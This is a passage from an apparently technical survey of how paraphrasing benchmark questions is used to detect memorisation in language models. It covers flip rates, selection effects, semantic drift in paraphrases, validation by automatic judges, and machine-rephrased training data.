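In the last row, the model lost a third of its right answers and its accuracy did not change at all, because it gained exactly as many as it lost. The flip rate, or the share of all items that change in either direction, was 11%. Two simple equations connect these quantities:

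Fall in accuracy = share of items turning wrong − share of items turning right

Flip rate = share of items turning wrong + share of items turning right

A model can therefore have a high flip rate and no fall in accuracy. Faghih and colleagues conclude that memorisation alone cannot explain the results, and that some apparent signs of contamination may come from general sensitivity to wording.

That conclusion is sound, but it does not rule out memorisation. The number of items that change from wrong to right roughly indicates how often wording matters for reasons other than a stored answer. If the original wording had no advantage, about as many items should change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. More losses than gains therefore show that it had some advantage, and memorisation is one possible source. Navarro Carranza also found changes in both directions, with losses clearly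 in the majority.

A larger model can be much more consistent across wordings than a smaller one and still lose about as much accuracy when questions are paraphrased. Among the Qwen3 models on GSM8K, the mismatch rate dropped from 17.7% for the smallest to 4.1% for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. The fall in average accuracy was similar, at 4.4 points for the smallest and 5.4 for the largest.

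### How selecting right answers creates a loss

The percentage of right answers a model loses when questions are paraphrased is easy to misread. Suppose a model has never trained on any of a benchmark's 1,000 items. It always gets 700 right and 100 wrong, however they are worded, and it gets each of the other 200 right in half of all possible wordings.

On the original test, the model answers the 700 and about 100 of the unstable items correctly, for a score of 80%. Its score on a paraphrased test is about the same, but half of the unstable items it first got right are now wrong, and half of those it first got wrong are now right.

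| | Right on the paraphrase | Wrong on the paraphrase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Wrong on the original | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Suppose a model scores 80% on both the original and the paraphrased versions of a 1,000-item test. An evaluator who paraphrases only the 800 items the model first answered correctly will see accuracy fall from 100% to 93.75%, and may conclude that the model had memorised 50 answers. An evaluator who paraphrases only the 200 items it got wrong will see accuracy rise from 0% to 25%, and may conclude that paraphrasing helps. Both changes result from how the items were selected. The 800 correct items include some that the model got right only because the original wording happened to suit it, and it will miss some of these on a second attempt.

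Any model with unstable items will lose some of its right answers, however good the test. This affects how to read the share of right answers lost, which Faghih et al. present as evidence of larger failures than average accuracy reveals. GPT-4.1's results on GSM8K show the opposite distortion. It lost 17 right answers and gained 13 under paraphrasing, but the percentages look like a clear gain. It kept 98% of its right answers and corrected 22% of its wrong ones, and it had many more right answers to lose. Navarro Carranza and Lunardi et al. both scored all the items in both conditions, so selection does not explain the falls they found.

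Now suppose the model in the example has memorised the answers to 60 of the 100 items it could never solve, but can recall them only when it sees the original wording. It gets 860 of the originals right and 800 of the paraphrases. When the items are paraphrased, 110 answers change from right to wrong and 50 change from wrong to right. The unstable items account for 50 changes in each direction, which cancel out, so the fall of 6 points comes entirely from the 60 memorised items.

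The evaluator would get the same figures if the model had memorised nothing and those 60 items were easier to understand in their original wording. Distinguishing these explanations requires information beyond the two lists of results, such as the clean model's results in Sun and colleagues' design.

The choice of denominator also matters when evaluators compare strong and weak models. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 500 problems each from GSM8K, MMLU and a set of harder mathematics problems, with an average of 20 rewordings per problem that included changes of tone, framing and layout. They counted a problem as lost if the model solved the original but failed at least one rewording, and as gained if it failed the original but solved at least one rewording. Strong models lost far more problems than they gained, while some weak models gained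 more than they lost. Net loss rose almost linearly with accuracy on the originals (correlation 0.98), and the researchers conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording.

Much of this pattern follows from arithmetic. Let p be accuracy on the originals, and suppose that every model loses the same share a of its right answers and gains the same share b of its wrong ones. Then:

Net loss = a × p − b × (1 − p) = (a + b) × p − b

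The net loss rises linearly with p, even though all the models are equally sensitive to wording. The shares of right and wrong answers are therefore more informative than the net loss. The table compares two models on GSM8K, using shares calculated from Thakur and colleagues' figures.

| Model | Accuracy on the originals | Net loss | Share of right answers lost | Share of wrong answers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
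| Phi-4 | 93.4% | 49.4 points | 59% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.4% | 2.8 points | 94% | 83% |

Phi-4 had a much larger net loss in accuracy, but Mistral-7B, the weaker model, failed at least one rewording of almost every problem it had solved, so by that measure it is more fragile.

These shares also grow with the number of rewordings. A model that had a 95% chance of answering each wording correctly, independently of the others, would get all 21 versions of a problem right only 34% of the time. Phi-4 solved every version of 38% of the GSM8K problems. Its errors are surely not independent, but the calculation shows that occasional mistakes over many attempts can produce a low strict score, so a low score is not by itself evidence that the model memorised the original problems.

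### Falls on items that were not in the training data

*WinoWhat* searched public training data for items from WinoGrande, a benchmark of sentences with a blank and two possible words to fill it. In one item, pudding was at a store 15 minutes away and ready-made frosting was at a store 5 minutes away, and the item ends "The _ was closer." The researchers used five language models to draft rewordings of each sentence that put the blank last, as in "so the closer choice was the _". They picked the best draft for each sentence, corrected hundreds by hand and dropped 82 of the 1,267 original sentences as faulty.

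All ten models tested, from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OPT families, scored 6 to 12 points lower on the reworded sentences, on a test where guessing gives 50%. The researchers then asked whether memorisation caused the drop.

The training data of those ten models was not available, so the researchers turned to two other model families, Pythia and LLaMA 1. Pythia's training data was a public collection called The Pile. For LLaMA 1, the researchers used RedPajama, a public reproduction of its training data. They searched both collections for complete copies of the WinoGrande sentences. The Pile contained none, but RedPajama contained 22, or 1.7% of the benchmark. Each appeared once, in an academic paper that quoted it as an example.

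They tested whether LLaMA 1 tended to do better on the 22 sentences in RedPajama than on the rest. None of the four model sizes did significantly better, with p-values from 0.054 to 0.267. This is weak evidence of no effect, because 22 sentences are very few. If a model's accuracy is about 75%, its score on a set of that size has a standard error of about 9 points, so the test could easily miss a moderate benefit from memorisation.

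The results for Pythia are more useful. If memorising copies of the test questions causes the fall in accuracy, the fall should disappear when The Pile contains no copies.

| Pythia model | Original sentences | Reworded sentences | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 54% | 53% | 1 point |
| 2.8B | 60% | 52% | 8 points |
| 6.9B | 61% | 52% | 9 points |
| 12B | 63% | 52% | 11 points |

The fall remained, and it was greater in larger models. An evaluator without access to The Pile could easily have taken this as a sign that larger models had memorised more of the test. The search could have missed reworded copies, but they would have to be very common to explain why the largest model's accuracy fell by 11 points, which was almost its entire advantage over guessing.

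*WinoWhat* also compared two samples of 100 sentences. The first came from the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older and smaller test that is widespread online. Earlier work had found 58% of its items in RedPajama and about 30% in The Pile. The second came from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers have never been public, so the researchers labelled the sentences themselves. The table shows averages over the ten main models, calculated from the results in *WinoWhat*.

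| Sentences | Probable exposure | Originals | Rewordings | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande validation set | Low | 68.7% | 59.4% | 9.3 points |
| WinoGrande test set (100) | Answers never public | 67.9% | 58.5% | 9.4 points |
| Winograd Schema Challenge (100) | High | 81.9% | 58.0% | 23.9 points |

Scores on the rewordings were almost the same in all three rows. The models did much better on the original sentences of the older, widely available test, but this advantage of about 14 points vanished when the wording changed. Memorisation tied to exact wording would produce this pattern, so it may well explain part of the fall on that test. It is a poor explanation for the 9 points that the models also lost on sentences whose answers nobody had published. The two tests also differ in difficulty and style, which may account for some of the 14 points.

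The scoring changed along with the wording. For the original sentences, the researchers put each option in the blank and compared the probabilities the model gave to the words after it, such as "was closer". In the paraphrased questions the blank comes at the end, so no words from the original sentence follow it, and the researchers compared the probabilities of the options themselves. A model may then give "pudding" a higher probability than "frosting" partly because of how common each word is. The researchers suspect that this change in scoring explains the fall, and propose testing this with a version that combines the new wording with the old scoring. Some of the rewordings may also be flawed. An example in the instructions to the paraphrasing models reverses the answer by changing a question about which item would be less noticeable into one about which would be more noticeable.

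The fall in accuracy could have come from the wording or the scoring, so *WinoWhat* does not establish that the models are fragile to wording. This ambiguity matters less for the question of memorisation, because the fall occurred in models whose training data apparently did not contain the items.

*PersistBench* (2026), a very new benchmark, offers a similar check without a search. It tests whether assistants that store information about a user bring it into conversations where it does not belong. Its researchers reworded 50 items to see how much the results depended on phrasing. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate changed from 36% to 34%, Llama 4 Maverick's from 70% to 64% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68% to 76%. The models are unlikely to have trained on such new items, so these changes give an idea of how much scores can move without contamination. The largest change, 8 points, is a net difference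 of only four answers, yet it is about the size of the falls that Navarro Carranza found with six times as many questions. Samples this small cannot distinguish a modest effect of memorisation from ordinary variation in scores.

### Other advantages of the original wording

If most models do better on the original wording and memorisation does not fully explain it, the original must have some other advantage. One possibility is a shortcut, a pattern in how a benchmark's questions are written that helps a model guess the answer and that rewording may remove. Unlike a memorised item, a shortcut learned from some questions can help a model answer others it has never seen.

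*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) separated shortcuts from memorisation by writing new test items. It started from MNLI, which asks a model to read two sentences and decide whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. In many MNLI items, cues in the second sentence alone give away the answer. The researchers wrote 168 new items with the same kind of cues and 148 without them, then removed all the nouns. Models that relied on memorised items should no longer have coped with the missing words in either new set, while models that relied on cues should still have coped where the cues were present.

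With nouns removed, eight language models kept 50% to 75% of their above-chance performance on new items with cues, close to the level on MNLI, and 37% to 57% on new items without them. When only nouns and verbs remained, the models kept more of their performance on the items without cues, perhaps because many cues are other kinds of words, such as "not". A single annotator labelled most of the new items, and the experiment deleted words instead of paraphrasing them, but it still shows that models can use a benchmark's cues on entirely new questions. A paraphraser who does not know about the cues may remove them by accident, and the resulting fall in accuracy would look like a sign of memorisation.

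The type of rewording also matters, and Thakur and colleagues found that largely the same types reduced accuracy most in all eight models. Addressing the problem to someone in a particular role, such as an artist or a chef, and changing the order of paragraphs were among the most damaging. One of their examples turns a question about the total thickness of four books into a series of smaller questions that ends with the total. Phi-4 had solved the original, but its answer to the reworded version was that it did not have enough information. Models with different training data would not necessarily have memorised the same items, so the similar pattern across models suggests that some rewordings make a problem harder to follow.

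The same reasoning may apply to the results on GSM8K. All 13 models that Faghih and colleagues tested did worse on the paraphrases by similar amounts, though they ranged from a small Qwen3 model that solved 63% of the original questions to GPT-4.1-mini, which solved 95%. It would be surprising if such different models had all memorised about the same share of the test. But they all answered paraphrases by the same author, and any paraphrase that accidentally changed the correct answer would have counted against every model.

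## How often does a paraphrase change the correct answer?

Suppose a paraphraser turns "Ana buys 4 boxes of 6 pens and gives away 5" into "Ana buys 4 boxes of 6 pens and gives away all but 5". The paraphrase adds only two words, but it changes the number of pens Ana has left from 19 to 5. This kind of unintended change in meaning is called semantic drift. If the evaluator keeps the old answer key, a model that correctly answers 5 will be marked wrong. Nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the paraphrase was faulty or the model couldn't cope with new wording.

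### How drift arises

When a paraphrase changes the correct answer, a small change in wording is often the cause. Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, had GPT-4o reword theorems from a library of computer-checked mathematics and then looked for rewordings that were no longer true. One theorem is that a number which divides each of two others also divides their sum. GPT-4o wrote that it divides the sum "exactly when" it divides each of them, which is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but does not divide 1. Another theorem is that the square of a real number's absolute value equals the square of the number. GPT-4o left out the condition that the number is real, and the statement fails for the imaginary number i. GPT-4o also changed "zero divides n" to the passive "n is divided by zero", which is undefined.

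Thomas and Thomas found similar problems in MathCheck, a published benchmark of arithmetic word problems with paraphrases by GPT-4 Turbo. One paraphrase replaced "four times as old" with "four times more than", which strictly means five times as old. Another changed 0.5 hours a day to 30 minutes a day, and all four models tested gave the total in minutes, 2,100, while the answer key still gave it in hours, 35. A third was so wordy that most of the models gave the length of a throw, 1,200 feet. The correct answer in the key was 200 feet, the distance by which the throw was out of range.

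A paraphrase can also make a pronoun ambiguous. In "After Ana gave Eva 5 pens, how many did she have?", "she" could be either of them. A paraphrase can also turn a list into a range. In an example from *InfiniteScienceGym* (Bentham and Srikumar, 2026), a benchmark of questions about artificial research data, the original question covers experiments with a pH of 4.0, 5.0 or 6.0. The paraphrase covers those with acidity from 4.0 to 6.0, which would include an experiment at 5.5 if the data had one.

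Rewriting a multiple-choice question but not its options, as in Navarro Carranza's procedure, can also make a second option correct. For example, a question might ask which gas plants take in to make food, with carbon dioxide and oxygen among the options. If the paraphrase asks which gas plants exchange with the air, both options are correct, but the key accepts only carbon dioxide.

### Changed answers and changed difficulty

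A paraphrase can make a question much harder without changing the correct answer. To check whether the answer has changed, Thakur and colleagues ask whether someone who reads only the new version would reach the same answer. Replacing "30 minutes" with "half an hour" passes this test, but replacing "8 days" with "72 hours" fails it. If a paraphrase passes and a model still answers it incorrectly, the model made the error.

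The distinction is useful when a rewording adds hints. One problem in the study asks for the total price of 4 apples at $3 and 2 oranges at $5. A rewording in the style of a computer program lists the prices and quantities, then gives the formula for the total. The answer is still $22, yet Qwen3-8B got the reworded problem wrong. Across eight models, rewordings of this type turned 41.2% of right answers wrong and 21.6% of wrong answers right. Even extra blank space, which cannot change the meaning of an arithmetic problem, turned 11.7% of right answers wrong.

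A model's answer can change when a question is paraphrased, even if the meaning stays close. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) traced one model's internal predictions for a question and an equivalent paraphrase. In the later layers, the predictions increasingly favoured the correct answer for the original wording but shifted towards a wrong one for the paraphrase.

Thomas and Thomas also found many failures that drift does not seem to explain. They took 43 theorems that every model answered correctly in the original wording and removed the paraphrases that their audit flagged. DeepSeek V3 changed its answer on at least one remaining paraphrase for 4.7% of the theorems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 41.9%. Both models answered the same paraphrases, so faulty items alone cannot explain a difference that large.

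### What unnoticed drift does to a score

The effect on a benchmark score depends on how a model responds to the faulty items. Let a be its accuracy on valid paraphrases and d the share of paraphrases whose correct answer has changed while the key has not. Let e be the probability that the model still gives the old answer on those. Then:

Measured accuracy = (1 − d) × a + d × e

Suppose a is 90% and d is 4%. The value of e is 0 for a careful reader, who always notices the change, and 1 for a memoriser, who recognises the item and gives the old answer anyway.

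Careful reader: 0.96 × 0.90 + 0.04 × 0 = 86.4%

Memoriser: 0.96 × 0.90 + 0.04 × 1 = 90.4%

The careful reader and the memoriser are equally accurate on valid paraphrases, but drift lowers the careful reader's score by 3.6 points and raises the memoriser's by 0.4. If both had scored 90% on the original test, an evaluator who treats a fall as a sign of memorisation would suspect the careful reader rather than the memoriser.

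Rearranging the formula gives the error in the score:

Measured accuracy − a = d × (e − a)

Drift lowers a model's score whenever the model gives the old answer on faulty items less often than it answers valid items correctly. If the model never gives the old answer, the loss reaches its maximum of d × a, which is higher for more accurate models.

A high value of e does not prove memorisation. In one MathCheck item, Alex weighs 2 pounds less than 4 times what Grace weighs, and the answer key gives 498. The paraphrase makes his weight "twice as much less 2 than twice the doubled weight of Grace", which gives 998 on a literal reading. The models still answered 498. They may have remembered the original problem, or they may have guessed what the awkward sentence was meant to say, as a person might.

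### Error rates in published paraphrases

Audits have found very different error rates. The table shows results for two sets of paraphrases, both written by language models.

| Paraphrases | Method of checking | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems with reworded connectives, such as "exactly when" (Thomas and Thomas) | Two annotators | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| MathCheck (Thomas and Thomas) | Reading by hand | 4 of 40 (10%) |
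| MathCheck (Thomas and Thomas) | Comparison of four models' answers | 4 of 129 (3%) |

How often a paraphrase changes the answer depends heavily on the type of rewording. The 47% applies only to rewordings of logical connectives, which are easy to get wrong. Thomas and Thomas flagged 11 of the roughly 316 paraphrases in the whole set, or 3.5%, though they did not read every one by hand. The samples are also small. With 4 faulty items in 40, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 24%.

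Bentham and Srikumar's results suggest how much the choice of paraphraser can affect accuracy. They tested each model on the same 500 questions, first in a fixed template and then as reworded by three models. A program generates the data and questions from random seeds, so the tested models cannot have memorised the answers.

| Model tested | Template | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
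| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 48.0% | 39.1% | 43.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.7% | 41.9% | 27.8% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24.2% | 23.2% | 22.7% | 22.2% |

Bentham and Srikumar also checked some of the paraphrases by hand, and report that quality varied significantly between the three paraphrasers. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by less than 2 points when GPT-OSS 20B wrote the paraphrases, but by 15 and 16 points with the other two paraphrasers, more than either of Navarro Carranza's models lost on any test. The weakest model in the table hardly changed, as the formula predicts for a model with few right answers to lose. If a third of the correct answers had changed, for example, drift alone could have lowered Claude's score by about 15 points. Some of the loss probably has another cause, because the paraphrases also replace exact column names such as "residual_glucose" with ordinary descriptions, which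 makes the data harder to find without changing the answer.

Simple automatic checks miss many of these errors. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the numbers in 400 paraphrases with those in the originals and rarely found a mismatch. But "gives away all but 5" would pass this check because it contains the same number as "gives away 5". The audit also found six paraphrases that stopped mid-sentence and eight arithmetic questions whose rewordings were identical, which guaranteed a perfect consistency score on those eight questions.

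Navarro Carranza's checks covered only length and whether the text had changed at all. If a paraphrase still failed after three retries, he used the original question, which would have made the measured drop slightly smaller. He then read some of the paraphrases and found added and missing information, but gave no error rate. An unknown share of the 6 to 10 point drops he measured therefore comes from changes in the questions' meaning.

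Writing a new key for every changed question is difficult. *Lazy Grounding* (2026), a study of attacks on AI search agents, deliberately rewrote questions so that their answers would change. Three annotators checked 40 of them. Every new answer was wrong for the original question, as intended, but the annotators could verify only 34 as correct for the rewritten one.

### One validation procedure, step by step

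Faghih and colleagues checked their paraphrases more thoroughly than most. Their procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-4.1-mini rewrites each question several times. Each prompt includes either a tip about structure, such as reordering the clauses, or a tone, such as formal or casual.
2. A filter removes paraphrases that share 80% or more of their words with the original, measured against the shorter text.
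3. GPT-4.1-mini judges whether each remaining paraphrase has the same meaning as the original, with nothing added or removed, and answers yes or no.
4. A separate, smaller model estimates whether each text follows logically from the other. Both directions must score at least 0.75.
5. Five annotators check a sample of 1,252 pairs by deciding whether the two questions "ask the exact same thing".

The fourth step checks whether each version follows from the other, because a lost qualifier may show up in only one direction. "Ana has some pens left" follows from "Ana has 19 pens left", but not the other way round.

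The annotators agreed with the automatic procedure on 92.4% of pairs from GSM8K, 94.6% from MATH-500, 96.9% from SimpleQA and 98.0% from TruthfulQA. These figures don't show how often the annotators agreed with one another. They also concern whether the paired questions have the same meaning, and questions that differ slightly in meaning can still have the same answer. The disagreement rate of 2% to 7.6% is therefore only a rough estimate of d, and probably too high.

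Those percentages are still large compared with the effects under study, which are mostly between 0 and 5 points. The table shows the most that drift could have lowered GPT-4.1's score, assuming that every disagreement was a changed answer the procedure had missed and that the model never gave the old answer on those items.

| Benchmark | Disagreement with people | Largest possible loss (d × a) | Actual fall for GPT-4.1 |
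|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 3.1% | 1.2 points | 0.9 points |
| TruthfulQA | 2.0% | 1.5 points | 2.6 points |
| GSM8K | 7.6% | 7.1 points | 4.3 points |
| MATH-500 | 5.4% | 5.1 points | 3.9 points |

On three of the four benchmarks, drift could explain the entire fall. It probably explains less, since some disagreements must be harmless, but the human check is not precise enough to confirm this.

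Faghih and colleagues also tried a stricter version on GSM8K, in which GPT-5 had to approve each paraphrase as well. Agreement with people rose to about 97.7%. They report that their conclusions did not change, which is clearly right for weak models such as the smallest Qwen3 model, whose mismatch rate went from 17.7% to 18.8%. But the rate fell by between a quarter and a half for strong models, from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, from 2.9% to 2.1% for GPT-4o and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. Each drop amounts to only about ten questions, and GPT-5 may have removed some paraphrases that were difficult but valid. Even so, faulty paraphrases may account for much of the little instability that strong models show. Strict filters also tend to leave less varied paraphrases.

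In this study, GPT-4.1-mini writes the paraphrases, acts as their first judge, helps to mark the answers to the factual questions and is one of the 13 models tested. If it misunderstands a question, it may write a paraphrase that fits its misunderstanding, approve it and then answer it consistently. It had the lowest mismatch rate on both mathematics benchmarks, though by a small margin. But its average accuracy on GSM8K fell by 5.3 points, more than GPT-4.1's, so there is no clear sign that it benefited from its multiple roles.

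### How reliable are automatic judges?

Language models had difficulty judging paraphrases two years ago, especially when the texts were very similar. In *PARAPHRASUS*, Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024) tested a small Llama 3 model (8 billion parameters) on ten collections of sentence pairs. They asked the model whether the sentences in each pair were "paraphrases", "semantically equivalent" or "expressing the same content". The table gives the percentage of wrong judgements.

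| Wording of the prompt | Very similar pairs, some of them paraphrases | Pairs that are not paraphrases | Pairs that are paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| "paraphrases" | 56.2 | 9.3 | 11.8 |
| "semantically equivalent" | 37.6 | 1.2 | 41.0 |
| "expressing the same content" | 41.7 | 1.6 | 36.4 |

The very similar pairs are the most relevant to drift. About 68% of them were not paraphrases, so labelling every pair "not a paraphrase" would have been wrong about 32% of the time, a lower error rate than the model had with any of these prompts. Changing two words in the prompt also made the model much stricter, so it wrongly accepted fewer pairs but wrongly rejected more.

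The agreement rates in Faghih and colleagues' study suggest that current judges are far stronger than that model, but people also disagree about close cases. In Michail and colleagues' study, an expert in semantics and a student labelled the 338 very similar pairs and initially disagreed on 56 (17%). Thomas and Thomas's two annotators reached only moderate agreement on 30 reworded theorems. For some pairs, there may be no definite fact about whether both wordings mean the same thing. It is probably easier to agree on whether they have the same correct answer.

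The choice of models used to check paraphrases and mark responses can also affect a study's main result. Thakur and colleagues used one model to write paraphrases, another to check that the answer was unchanged and a third to mark the responses. In their main setup, the tested models went from right to wrong on at least one rewording for an average of 45.9% of all problems. The figure was 36.2% with the same writer but a different checker and marker, and 34.0% when one different model filled all three roles. The researchers treat these shifts as within their margins of error, although the margins they report are only about 4 points either way. The order of the models from most to least fragile hardly changed, so the comparison between models is more trustworthy than the size of the effect. The researchers did not compare any of the judging models' decisions with human ones, and they acknowledge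 that all of these models could miss the same errors.

Thomas and Thomas proposed a check that does not require a judge. They give the original item and its paraphrase to several models, and flag the paraphrase if most models solve the original but fail the paraphrase. In a small test with planted errors, the check caught all eight paraphrases whose truth value no longer matched the answer key.

Thomas and Thomas then applied their method to MathCheck, where it flagged 4 of 129 groups of items. Removing those groups moved GPT-4o from second to fourth place among four models, because it had given the old answer on three of the faulty items. Its score barely changed, from 122 of 129 to 119 of 125, while Claude Haiku rose from 121 of 129 to 121 of 125. Thomas and Thomas conclude that the faulty items had inflated GPT-4o's score. However, the method flags items that most models fail, so removing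 them will always hurt a model that passes them, even if a paraphrase was merely difficult and that model had understood it. Someone still has to read the flagged items to tell the faulty ones from the difficult ones.

Thomas and Thomas read 40 of the groups and found four faulty paraphrases, including the one about Alex's weight. The check had also missed all four, because the models still gave the answers in the key. If several models had memorised a benchmark and ignored changes to its questions, their agreement would hide drift in the same way.

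## Are machine-written paraphrases too similar to the training text?

A paraphrase that keeps the correct answer can still be a weak test if it closely resembles the model's training text. It may reuse most of the original question's words, or it may have the typical style of language-model output, which is now common in training data. It may also come from the same model and instructions that a developer used to write paraphrases for training.

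A paraphrase can be far from the training text in one of these respects and close to it in another. For example, "Kindly determine the quantity of writing implements remaining in Ana's possession" shares almost no words with the original question about Ana's pens, but it has the stiff formality common in chatbot writing.

### Measuring the distance

The simplest measure of similarity is word overlap, which Faghih and colleagues kept below 80%. The paraphrase of the problem about Ana shares 9 of the original's 15 words, so its overlap is 60% and it would pass their filter. But the shared words include Ana's name, all three numbers, "boxes" and "pens", which are the words most likely to identify the problem. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, has the same weakness because it treats every change alike.

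Both measures also miss grammatical similarities. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, give the example of "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class". The two phrases share only the word "a", yet both follow the sequence article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. They call a sequence like this a syntactic template if it recurs often in a collection of texts.

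Embedding distance estimates how much two texts differ in meaning. A program converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A good paraphrase should therefore have an embedding close to the original's, whatever its wording. If the two are far apart, the evaluator cannot tell whether the wording is unusually different or the meaning has changed.

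Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a particular model:

Perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely tokens. Perplexity depends on style as well as words, and unlike the other measures, it also reflects the model's actual training. However, a low value can mean that the model memorised the text or trained on a paraphrase of it, or that the text is plain and conventional. Evaluators also need the model's probabilities, which developers of closed models often withhold.

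None of these measures shows whether a model has adapted to one particular paraphraser. That requires a test across generators. Researchers train a model on paraphrases from generator A, then test it on new paraphrases of the same questions from A and from an unseen generator B. Because B's paraphrases may simply be harder, the untrained model has to take both tests as well:

Generator effect = gain from training on A's paraphrases − gain from training on B's paraphrases

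Here each gain is the trained model's accuracy on one generator's test minus the untrained model's on the same test. Suppose training raises accuracy from 70% to 85% on generator A's paraphrases and from 66% to 72% on generator B's. The gains are 15 and 6 points, so 9 of the 15 points depend on the generator.

### How varied are the paraphrases that models write?

Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2023), in *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification*, found that ChatGPT's paraphrases were more varied than those of paid online workers. They repeated an earlier study in which workers had reworded 30 short sentences about banking, this time giving similar instructions to ChatGPT. In one version, the instructions also banned words that had been common in earlier paraphrases. The last column shows the average number of edits needed to turn the grammatical structure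 of one paraphrase into that of another with the same purpose.

| Writer and instructions | Paraphrases kept | Different words used | Structural difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5,649 | 946 | 13.7 |
| ChatGPT | 5,170 | 1,218 | 19.0 |
| People, some words banned | 5,941 | 1,487 | 15.5 |
| ChatGPT, some words banned | 5,143 | 1,656 | 18.4 |

This is evidence that machine paraphrases are not always uniform. But ChatGPT's sentences were longer on average, which probably accounts for part of the structural difference, and Cegin and colleagues chose settings that encourage varied output. Even with a large vocabulary, a set of paraphrases can leave out much of how people write. ChatGPT avoided slang and ungrammatical sentences, and about 5% of its paraphrases were oddly formal, such as "Which area has an institution mainly dedicated to handling money matters?"

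Machine-written text can also have a varied vocabulary without using words as people do. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro and Maloney, 2025) compared texts from four ChatGPT models with texts by 240 people. The models differed from the people on all six aspects of vocabulary use it measured. GPT-4.5 had a more diverse vocabulary than older models, yet it was one of the two models that differed most from the human writers. The study looked at ordinary texts, not paraphrases.

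Repeatedly paraphrasing a sentence may not keep moving it further from the original. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, tried 15 rounds with several models and found that the wording soon began to alternate between two similar forms. In one example, the original sentence described senators "steamrolling the opposition". By the seventh round they were "dominating the minority", in the eighth they were "overpowering the minority", and in the ninth they were dominating it again.

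To measure this, Wang and colleagues compared each paraphrase with the one from two rounds earlier. If d is the edit distance on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, then:

τ = 1 − average d(paraphrase i, paraphrase i − 2)

A perfect two-step cycle would give τ = 1. For English sentences, τ was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B and 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini. When a more elaborate prompt called for varied grammar and sentence structure, GPT-4o-mini's τ on longer texts fell from 0.80 to 0.67, but the cycle remained.

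The cycle also persisted when Wang and colleagues alternated four models from three families. Other models' paraphrases still became more predictable to Llama 3 8B, as measured by its perplexity, from round to round. They conclude that different models tend towards the same forms. This matters for evaluators such as Navarro Carranza, who always took the paraphraser from a different model family to avoid what he calls "style echo". Doing so prevents a model from answering questions written in exactly its own style, but the two families' styles may still be similar.

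Most paraphrase tests use only one round of paraphrasing, so they do not reach these cycles. Wang and colleagues suggest that models make larger changes in the first round and mostly swap synonyms after that. A first paraphrase can therefore differ substantially from its source, even though repeated rewording adds little further difference.

Shaib and colleagues compared the grammar of OLMo-7B's output with a 10-billion-token sample of the model's training text, which is public. About 76% of the grammatical templates in the model-written text appeared in the sample, compared with 35% for human-written text. The search covered only the most common patterns, so the result shows that models prefer common sentence structures, not that they copy sentences.

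These studies provide no direct evidence that a familiar style helps a model recall a memorised answer. Recall does not require a matching style, because the models that Yang and colleagues trained on machine-written rewordings did well on the original tests, which were written in a different style. A matching style might still make recall easier, but testing this would require training a model on known items and then changing only the style of the test questions.

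A familiar style could also raise scores without any memorised answer, because the text is easier for the model to process. That would fit Reddy M and Karmakar's finding that GPT-4o scored higher on its own paraphrases, but GPT-4.1-mini scored lower on the ones it wrote.

### Rephrased web text in training data

Developers now deliberately train models on large amounts of machine-written paraphrase. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini et al., 2024) introduced the method, called WRAP, in which a language model rewrites web pages and a new model is trained on a mixture of the rewritten and original text. In one comparison, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on such a mixture predicted varied text better than models trained on twice as much real data.

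The original rephraser was a small Mistral model, according to *RePro* (2025), a later study of the same technique. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two common kinds of rewriting, one that turns a page into clear, Wikipedia-style prose and one that turns it into questions and answers. Question-and-answer rewriting brings training text closer to the form of a benchmark.

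Rephrasing has since been done on a much larger scale. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes a rephrasing method used in preparing a training set of 7 trillion tokens. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports more than 8 trillion machine-written tokens for a newer family of models, of which about 6.5 trillion are rephrased web text. The largest model in the family was trained on a total of 17 trillion tokens.

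Some of this text closely resembles test questions. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes FinePhrase, a public collection of 486 billion tokens. A small model produced it by rewriting web pages as tables with a question and answer, lists of frequently asked questions, tutorials, and mathematical word problems with worked solutions. Training on FinePhrase therefore exposes a model to a huge number of machine-written word problems before it is given a paraphrased arithmetic test.

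How uniform these problems are depends on the model that writes them. Niklaus and colleagues had several models write 10,000 word problems each. Qwen3 began 7,619 of its problems with the label "Problem:", while SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings. They call this kind of uniformity template collapse. A shared label is only weak evidence that the problems themselves are similar, but the difference in openings shows that one prompt can produce far less variety from one model than from another.

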